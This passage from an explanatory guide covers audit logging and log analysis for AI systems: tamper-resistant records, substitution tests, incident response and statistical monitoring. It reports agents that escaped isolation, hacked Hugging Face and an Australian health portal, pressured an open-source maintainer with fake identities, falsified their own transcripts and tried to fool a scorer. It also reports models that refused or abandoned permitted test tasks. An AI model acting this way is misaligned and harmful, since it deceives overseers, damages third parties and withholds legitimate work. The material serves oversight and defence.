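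This check also has gaps. A bill shows that a call took place but not what the validator did with the response. A team could also send some prompts to a second provider unknown to the auditor. An operator that runs its own model, as xAI does, receives no bill for its users' requests, so the users must supply the independent count. In Crosby and Wallach's design, anyone who submits an event can demand proof that it is in the log. An outside tester could send 59 requests to a chatbot, keep copies and later ask the company for the matching records. By the formula for seeded faults, finding all 59 would support a recording rate of about 95%, provided that the company couldn't tell the tester's requests from anyone else's.

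### Keeping the record out of the model's reach

None of these methods helps if the model writes its own record, because a hash chain would preserve a false account just as it would a true one. An agent that can run commands could also falsify its transcript if it has permission to write to the log.

The program that sends the prompt is better placed than the model to keep the record. It can log the attempt before the model receives anything and store the raw response before any other code handles it. The model doesn't need access to the stored records or the key that signs them. Kamimura's draft names the "AI system" as the issuer that signs each event. For the scanner team, that should mean the software around the model, never the model itself.

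The same reasoning applies to people, which is one argument for automatic logging, one of the shared requirements that Birkholz and colleagues list. They also recommend write-once storage, where new records can be added but nobody can overwrite old ones. Ideally, the programmers who maintain the scanner pipeline would not have permission to delete its records, and whoever administers the records would have no stake in how the model performs.

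### A sealed record can still be wrong

Even if the scanner team does all of this and the auditor finds every record in place, the record shows only what the software logged and when. The logged decisions may still have been bad. If the validator had changed F12's severity from a true value to a false one, the receipt would be just as valid. Kamimura notes that a logged denial likewise shows that the system reported a refusal, and when, but not that it was right to refuse. The format allows the log to store only a hash of the prompt, so an auditor who wants to judge the refusal has to get the prompt elsewhere.

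The model name in the record can also be false from the start. The team's software copies it from the provider's response, and the provider may have an incentive to misstate it. A provider that sells access to an expensive model can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. The risk is greatest with relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent measurements that found misleading model names among relays on a meaningful scale.

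### Which model wrote the response?

In the second half of 2026, researchers published several methods for detecting substitution, most of which look for response patterns that distinguish one model from another. When asked to pick a random number, letter or colour from a short list, a model tends to give some answers more often than others, and those answers differ between models. Miao and colleagues send a relay 250 requests, asking each of five such questions 50 times on average, and compare the spread of answers with that of an endpoint they trust. They combine the five comparisons into one approximate p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both endpoints behaved identically.

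In a trial on 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each model was substituted for each of the others, and the test detected a high proportion of the 240 substitutions. For the four models with calculated costs, an audit cost less than five cents once the trusted answers were on file. But a relay that recognises the test questions can evade detection by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. Because the test compares behaviour, a hidden instruction or a changed setting can also make the genuine model fail.

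False accusations are a serious problem for this approach. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, used requests for random numbers and strings to compare companies that offered the same model. Their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute this to real differences in how the companies run the model, such as storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Whether such a copy is still "the same model" depends on what the customer was promised. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' own standing instructions to the model can cause text-based tests to accuse honest providers. Its method instead compares which tools each model uses, and it told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

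*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both false accusations and providers that substitute only some of the responses. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each returned text is to it, meaning how improbable the model finds the words. The score for a response is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

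If an honest provider uses unusual settings, the scores of all responses tend to shift together, whereas a substitute adds individual responses with very high scores. The method therefore first adjusts the temperature in its calculation until the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the shared shift. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

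The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. The researchers then mixed in responses from cheaper or older models, in 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. When one response in ten came from the substitute, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total.

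The method did worst at detecting Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. When its responses came from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. It detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Responses from the same older model served by another company were much easier to detect. This failure should worry an auditor because a provider can easily substitute the previous version without telling anyone, and two versions of a model can differ a good deal in accuracy. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on models whose developers keep the weights private.

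Most of these tests examine the service on the day of the audit, but a dispute is usually about a report from months earlier. Outside auditors typically have to work after the fact, with no control over the prompts or the provider's logs, so *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for evidence in the summaries of reasoning that some services return with an answer. *API-TAIL* might also work on old calls, since it needs only the prompts and the returned texts, which the scanner team has stored. The team would need a few hundred calls from the period and a threshold calibrated on similar prompts. An alarm would mean that some of the responses probably came from another model, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the response containing the invented F47 was among them.

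## How does the record help after an incident?

Suppose the scanner team changes its prompt. Version 7 had the model choose the most important findings. Version 8, in use since a Monday morning, also has it group related ones. Nine days later, a manager asks about finding F43, which her report lists as urgent but nobody can find on the network. The scan behind that report produced only 40 findings, so the model must have invented F43, and this time the validator didn't catch it.

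The team now has to find out how far the fault spread, stop it and correct the reports. Each step uses different fields of the audit record.

| Step | What the team asks | Fields it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Is F43 a real finding? | Report identifier, provided items, raw response |
| Find every affected report | Where else did this happen? | Prompt version, provided items, raw responses, reason codes |
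| Stop the cause | What changed before the first case? | Times, settings, and versions of the prompt, model and validator |
| Reconstruct events | What happened to each invented entry? | Entry outcomes, values before and after, human edits |
| Notify people | Who relied on a faulty report? | Report identifier, user |
| Correct the reports | What should the report have contained? | Provided items with their hashes, final text |

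The record of a call identifies the user who started it but not the people who read the report, so the team also needs a distribution list.

### Separating caught faults from missed ones

The team first searches by prompt version and finds 60 calls that used version 8, each for a different report. It then searches those 60 for the reason code "unknown_identifier" and gets 17. In those 17 reports, the validator dropped an invented identifier, so this search doesn't identify the reports to recall. The manager's report isn't among them, because an entry that passes the validator gets no reason code.

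To find the faults that got through, the team has to compare every entry in the 60 raw responses with the items provided in the same call. They find 19 responses with at least one invented identifier.

| Reports written with prompt version 8 | Number | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented no identifier | 41 | Nothing for this fault |
| The validator dropped every invented identifier | 16 | Checks whether the report came out too short |
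| An invented identifier reached the report | 3 | Corrects the report and tells its readers |

One of the three faulty reports also appears among the 17 with a reason code, because the validator dropped one invented entry from that response and accepted another. The team would have missed this report if they had sorted whole calls instead of single entries.

In all three cases, the validator had compared the identifiers with last month's findings, which went up to F44, so it accepted F43. The team can discover this only if the record includes a hash of the list that the validator used. The validator's version number isn't enough, because the right version of the code was run with the wrong data.

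The team could have found the three faulty reports from the final reports and the old scans, but it needed the audit record to see that the model was inventing identifiers in almost a third of its calls and that the validator was catching most of them. The team now goes back to version 7, gives the validator the current list and issues three corrected reports. It keeps the faulty versions because someone may have acted on them.

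### Warnings that nobody acted on

In the largest incident of this kind so far, OpenAI had warnings weeks before it understood them. In July 2026 it was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. It ran the models as tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

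In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes two alerts that came before the break-in. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through an internal server, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made that server unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day the agents built a new message board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems.

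OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, and responders even found the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see how much the messages mattered. The next alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which is true of the week of the break-in.

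Better logging alone wouldn't have fixed that. OpenAI is now writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run. When its monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that claim knowing how the incident had unfolded, and the outside investigators had no remit to assess its safeguards.

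The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reacted much faster to an incident later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and had used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

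That hour is counted from the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact and that it had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran. An incident record should therefore include the times of both the first harmful action and the alert. A team that measures only its response time can appear fast even if it takes a long time to detect incidents.

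AISI then reviewed all 122 of its runs of the same challenge, across seven models, as the scanner team had done with its 60 calls. It used automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the difference between the models is less certain than the counts suggest.

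### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Reading every run is much harder when there are more than a thousand and each is enormous. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and talked in some depth with nine of its researchers.

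The two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning, and was often millions of tokens long.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but a poor way to estimate how many agents used the board or learn what the others were doing there. Like searching the scanner team's records by reason code, it returns only cases with signs that somebody already knows to look for. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in total.

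The investigators tested how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. The scanner team could run a similar check by picking 100 findings from issued reports and tracing each to a stored response.

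The transcripts lacked a basic field, the time of each action. They gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators worked out approximate times themselves and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time. Saving a time with every action would have taken very little effort while the agents were running.

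No person could read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call "often-unreliable". One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

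GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. They say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones they could examine by hand, though they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

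Some of their findings depend less than others on the model's judgement. They sorted the board's messages into types mainly by searching for fixed patterns of text, which anyone with the data can repeat. Their account of why agents joined the attack relies much more on what the analysis agents selected and how they summarised it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places marked in the text. One marked removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in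 influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### A second record from someone else

The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small falsifications but couldn't rule out others. Anyone investigating agents therefore needs at least one source that the agents couldn't reach, in addition to protections that keep stored records from changing.

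The message board was some help here, because the investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. But agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators think deletions were unlikely but can't rule them out. A response team should copy its records before doing anything else, including restarting the machines that hold them.

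Hugging Face's records were a better check because it is a separate company and had collected them on its own systems for its own reasons. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July.

The two companies also learned from their records that they were investigating the same event. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. Until then, Hugging Face had not known who its attacker was, and OpenAI had an alert it could not explain. The companies could connect the two investigations because the same exact identifiers appeared in both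 sets of records, which is another reason for the scanner team to store the provider's identifier for every request.

OpenAI's report and the investigators' report agree on the main events, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be. The investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew partly on their work when it wrote its report. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit didn't include checking it or judging how well OpenAI had investigated.

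The two reports differ in emphasis. OpenAI writes that agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. A company that believed the first explanation might respond by hiding the answers better, which wouldn't help much if the second is right.

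OpenAI's timeline and the investigators' data also cover different periods. The timeline goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the internal server. The first message to other agents followed on 12 May. Nearly all of the investigators' data came from 7 July or later, because OpenAI had set the period they were to examine. Someone with only those transcripts could easily think the message board arose during one test in July, although agents had already been leaving one another messages for two months.

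### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and testing for other organisations that its models had affected, and in mid-August it found some in Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's account. OpenAI had asked a model to use published statistics to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and the model found a way into non-public parts of a government service. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files and credentials, but no individual patient records.

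An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. In Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese confirmed the month and said that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports his complaint that his government heard nothing until 10 September. OpenAI sent its message to a general government mailbox, and it didn't reach the Australian Cyber Security Centre until 15 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

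| Incident | Harmful activity began | Operator noticed | Operator told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July (production systems) | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its report |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |

The 84 days between the access and the notice fall into two parts with different causes. For about the first eight weeks, nobody knew about the intrusion. The government's systems had not detected it either, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. OpenAI might never have found out without stored records of what its models had done in June.

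OpenAI then took nearly four more weeks to tell the government, and a better log of the model's actions wouldn't have shortened that by much. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and says it should have handled its response better. A team can avoid some of this delay by deciding beforehand who sends a notice and keeping a working security contact for each organisation whose systems its software can reach. The law may also set a deadline.

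OpenAI's review covered activity at four Australian agencies. At one of them, Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and overall survey statistics. OpenAI could use the records to list what the agents took, but not to determine how much of it should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's own rules. Only the agency can answer such questions, so the notice has to go out before they are settled.

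### From the order of events to the cause

Knowing what happened, and in what order, doesn't establish why. The scanner team's record shows that the model began inventing identifiers on the Monday when prompt version 8 came into use and the provider switched to a new version of the model. Either change, or the two together, could be the cause.

The team can separate the effects of the prompt and the model by experiment, because it has kept the provided items and both prompts. It reruns the 60 sets of findings with each prompt on each version of the model. Suppose the new model invents identifiers in two of the 60 calls with prompt 7, and the old model does so in 18 of 60 with prompt 8. The prompt is then the main cause. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team can run only half of this comparison, though the result for prompt 7 on the new model would still be very informative.

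Anthropic faced a harder version of this problem in August 2025, when users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs. The first, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for one model to servers set up for much longer inputs. The other two began on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first bug worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, that bug affected 16% of the model's requests. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them to the change, which looked harmless.

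Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic's privacy controls limit how and when staff may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examining the faulty answers they needed to find or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic evidently had the routing data, since it could later calculate what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers, but it said it lacked a clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. A record that keeps the server, software version and time separate from the text would let engineers count complaints by server without reading anyone's conversation. They would still need some of the text to understand a bug that put Thai characters into English answers.

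One of the bugs also came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic couldn't reproduce it on Claude Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for that model anyway. This was sensible, because undoing a suspect change usually takes little effort and doesn't require proof of the cause. But Anthropic could say in its postmortem only that this bug may have affected Sonnet 4.

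Comparing runs can also rule out an explanation that is too simple. In a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior, because the agent behaved the same way in some other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The Hugging Face investigators couldn't vary one factor at a time to find out why agents cheated, because OpenAI had locked the main model away after the incident, even from its own researchers. Agents that cheated usually had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs it uses have this defect, so the impossible tasks probably contributed. But OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may have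 contributed too. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The investigators also found that at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. They think an outside process probably ended the runs, since the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget together, but they don't know what it was. An agent's transcript can't show why the agent stopped if the cause was outside the agent. A log from the software that starts and stops the agents might have shown the cause.

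## How can many records reveal systematic misbehaviour?

The scanner team investigated F43 because a manager noticed a finding that nobody could locate. Readers can't notice other faults from a single report. Leaving a payroll server's flaw out of one report may be a reasonable choice among 40 findings, but if the model leaves out payroll servers in 300 reports, something is probably wrong, even though each reader sees a plausible list of ten. Similarly, one invented identifier means little, but the team should worry if the number rises from 20 a week to 40 after a model update.

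Finding such patterns requires comparing many records. Most of the comparisons need only simple arithmetic if the team has kept the accepted entries and omitted items as well as the drops.

### Is this week's drop rate unusual?

Suppose the whole company now uses the team's software, and the model returns 5,000 entries a week. The validator normally drops 2% of them, or 100. The number varies by chance from week to week. If every entry has the same 2% chance of failing, independently of the others, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is

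√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9

Factories have long used control charts, which flag a count for inspection when it falls more than three standard deviations from its average. Here the limits are about 70 and 130. Chance alone would produce a week above 130 less than once in ten years, so such a week warrants an inquiry. A week below 70 also warrants one, because the validator may have stopped catching faults.

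The chart detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the true rate rises to 3%, the first week's count has about a 95% chance of exceeding the limit. At 2.5%, each week's count has about a 31% chance, so the alarm takes three weeks on average. At 2.2%, it would take most of a year. Adding up four weeks at a time helps detect moderate changes. The expected count is then 400 and the limit about 459, and at a rate of 2.5% the count would exceed that limit 97% of the time.

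Each reason code also needs its own limit. If unknown identifiers normally account for 20 of the 100 drops and rise to 40, the total rises only to 120, which triggers no alarm. A separate limit of about 33 for unknown identifiers would trigger one.

The calculation fails when entries aren't independent, and entries from the same call usually aren't. They come from one prompt and one run of the model, so a single faulty response can contain a dozen bad entries. With *m* entries per call and a correlation of *r* between them, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 12 entries and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, which raises the standard deviation to about 14 and the upper limit to about 143. A team that kept the limit at 130 would get a false alarm roughly every 60 weeks. The team could instead count the calls with at least one drop,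 or measure how much the count varied in past weeks when nothing was wrong.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats detecting anomalies and diagnosing failures as separate tasks. The team would first check whether the prompt, validator or model changed that week, but the model's name may not reveal an update. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that the hosting company Together AI switched customers of one DeepSeek model to a newer version on the day that version was released, without changing the model's name. A sudden step in the drop rate might be the customer's first sign of such a switch.

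### Sampling what the model left out

The drop rate covers only what the model returned. To find important omissions, someone has to look at the omitted items, and there are usually too many to read. Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to search a company's documents for those relevant to a lawsuit, because the software rejects most of the documents. They use an elusion test, in which people check a random sample of the rejected documents. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, the documentation for one such program, defines the elusion rate as the percentage of the rejected documents that the checkers judge relevant.

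In 333 calls like the original scanner call, the model omits about 10,000 findings. Suppose an analyst checks 500 of them, chosen at random, and judges that five were urgent and belonged in a report. That is 1%, so the model probably missed about 100 urgent findings in all. If the reports contained 400 urgent findings, the model's recall, the share of relevant items it found, is

400 / (400 + 100) = 80%

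This estimate is rough because it rests on only five findings. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.33% to 2.3%, or between 33 and 232 missed findings, which puts recall between 63% and 92%. Checking 2,000 findings and identifying 20 urgent ones would narrow the recall range to about 72% to 87%.

Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. If the reports had contained only 50 urgent findings, the same 1% would mean that the model had found a third of them. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than vendors imply. The usual margins apply to the whole sample, but recall depends on the few relevant documents in it.

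The people who check the sample can introduce errors. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, lists the bias that arises when reviewers know that the software rejected every document they are reading. The scanner team can avoid this by mixing selected and omitted findings and hiding which is which. The same analyst then also applies the same standard to both groups. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same danger with a method meant to keep the sample from predetermining the answer.

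*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a law firm's trial of generative AI on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert had judged 1,000 documents sampled at random from the whole collection, rather than just from the rejected documents, and found 73 relevant. The AI tool had found 87.7% of these (95% interval 78% to 94%), while an older machine-learning process had found 64.4% (52% to 75%).

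The comparison was unfair to the older process, which kept a document only if a junior lawyer also considered it relevant. When both methods needed a junior lawyer's agreement, the older one found 64% of the relevant documents and the AI tool 59.5%. Without that requirement, the older one found 97.2% and the AI tool 88%. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers had accepted. A recall figure therefore partly measures agreement with whoever judged the sample. The scanner team should have two analysts judge some findings independently and report how often they disagree.

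### A skewed model or skewed material?

Suppose the company that supplies the scanner team's model also sells server software, and the team suspects that the model passes over flaws in that software. The audit trail contains 2,000 findings about the supplier's software and 2,000 about a competitor's. The model selected 19% of the findings about the supplier's software and 25% of those about the competitor's. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two sets of findings may differ in ways that explain it.

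| Severity | Supplier's software: selected | Competitor's software: selected |
|---|---|---|
| High | 240 of 600 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Low | 140 of 1,400 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 380 of 2,000 (19%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) |

In this invented example, the model treated both companies alike at each level of severity. It selected fewer of the supplier's flaws because fewer of them were serious. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar procedure for linking an agent's behaviour to its results. The procedure starts with a risk ratio, which here would be 19/25, or 0.76, and then adjusts for other differences. The paper also advises against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

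If the gap had remained at each level of severity, bias in the model would be a more likely explanation, but the findings might still differ in ways nobody had recorded. To test whether the name itself affects selection, the team takes 200 stored prompts, picks one finding in each and runs two versions that are identical except that one names the competitor's software in that finding and the other names the supplier's. Suppose the model selects the finding in both versions of 40 prompts, in neither version of 130 and in only one version of the other 30. In 24 of those 30, it selects the finding only under the competitor's name, and in six only under the supplier's.

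If the name made no difference, those 30 cases should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur in about one in 700 tests. Random variation between runs also produces such cases, but it favours neither name, so it makes the test less sensitive without biasing it. A more serious weakness is that the model may recognise a well-known flaw from the rest of the description, so changing the name would hide little.

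The same method can test whether the order of the findings affects which ones the model selects. If the model mostly selects findings near the top of the list, the scanner may have listed the worst ones first. The team can shuffle the same 40 findings and run the prompt again. If the model still favours whatever is at the top, position is influencing its selection.

A team that makes many such comparisons will find some differences that are due to chance. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for 20. The 24-to-6 split, at about 0.14%, would pass. If the team had tried 100 pairs of companies and reported only the most striking, the threshold would be 0.05% and the same result would fail. The team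 should therefore record every comparison it tries. It can also look for patterns in January's records and test only the strongest suspicion on February's.

### What researchers found in thousands of transcripts

Most published work of this kind uses transcripts of AI agents taking tests. These transcripts are much longer than a scanner call. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute described a study of 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles. The usual result of such a test is the share of puzzles each model solved at least once.

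The researchers read some transcripts by hand and then measured all of them. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score alone would have looked like a measure of ability, even though it had not engaged with the task in nearly a third of its attempts. A chart of transcript lengths and a keyword search were enough to discover this without an AI.

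Three other models gave up in less obvious ways, for instance by declaring a puzzle impossible or telling the user what to do next. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label individual messages from a subset of transcripts, which it did more reliably than labelling whole transcripts. They only spot-checked its labels, so their figures for giving up are less reliable than those for outright refusals.

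The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project runs many agents on the same tests and records what they do. Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 runs of nine models on nine tests, and had GPT-5 search 2,184 of the transcripts for specific behaviours. In eight cases on one test, an agent had found the answer online, in the test's published data or in a paper. On an airline customer-service test, the search showed that an official file of worked examples contained questions from the test. The researchers had to exclude the affected runs, on which they had already spent about $1,000. Every run with that file had the same advantage, and the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

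Kirgis and colleagues found a different problem when they examined 13 models' transcripts from the airline test. Many of the apparent failures came from flaws in the test itself. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every model failed, particularly those that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. After AI readers had identified possible errors, the researchers checked each task by hand and found that 25 of the 50 were flawed. Nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers excluded these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

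GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but the transcripts also showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules roughly four times as often. That comparison is based on only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

### How reliable are AI log readers?

An AI log reader is a language model that reads stored records and labels the behaviour in them. Its labels are also model outputs, so they can be wrong. *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for examining agents' logs, separates facts that ordinary code can extract from judgements that need a model. The scanner team should do the same, using code to establish that F47 was not among the provided items and an AI reader only for questions such as whether the model's introduction exaggerates a risk.

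Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested whether two models could detect four kinds of flaw in agent tests by reading the logs. People then reviewed 742 of the labelled transcripts.

| Flaw | Real cases found: GPT-5.4 | Real cases found: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct flags: GPT-5.4 | Correct flags: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
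|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was available to the agent | 70% | 42% | 39% | 62% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 37% | 31% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 44% | 62% | 69% |
| A tool failed | 74% | 17% | 16% | 12% |

The readers did worst on tool failures, perhaps because commands often fail in these tests and a reader needs to know which failures the designers intended. Several of the figures are very uncertain, such as the 17%, which has a 95% interval from 0% to 46%. The reviewers could see the readers' labels, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, the readers found real problems, including agents that looked up a programming project's later history and copied the official fix.

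When a fault is rare, most flags will be false even if the reader is fairly good. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the cases where the answer was available and correctly cleared 84% of the other transcripts. If only ten of 1,000 transcripts had this flaw, a reader with those rates would flag seven of them and wrongly flag about 158 others, so a person must check the flags before anyone reports a count.

Checking flags doesn't reveal what the log reader missed. Kapoor and colleagues checked between 31 and 49 flagged runs on each of three tests, for one behaviour per test, and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. They didn't measure misses, because confirming that a behaviour is absent from a long transcript takes much more work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and others, recommends reviewing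 unflagged transcripts too, ideally without showing the reviewers the AI's labels. This is an elusion test applied to the log reader. If a fault is very rare, a sample of unflagged records probably won't contain it, so the team would have to add seeded faults to copies of the records.

Once the team knows the reader's error rates, it can correct a count for them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, use a formula from medical testing:

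true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the reader flags, and specificity is the share of other records it clears. For available answers, Sonnet's sensitivity was 42% and its specificity was 95%. If it flagged 10% of a new set of transcripts, the corrected estimate of the share of real cases would be (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.42 − 0.05), or 13.5%. This correction works only if the error rates still apply to the new set, and Mohl and colleagues found that they varied a lot between tests.

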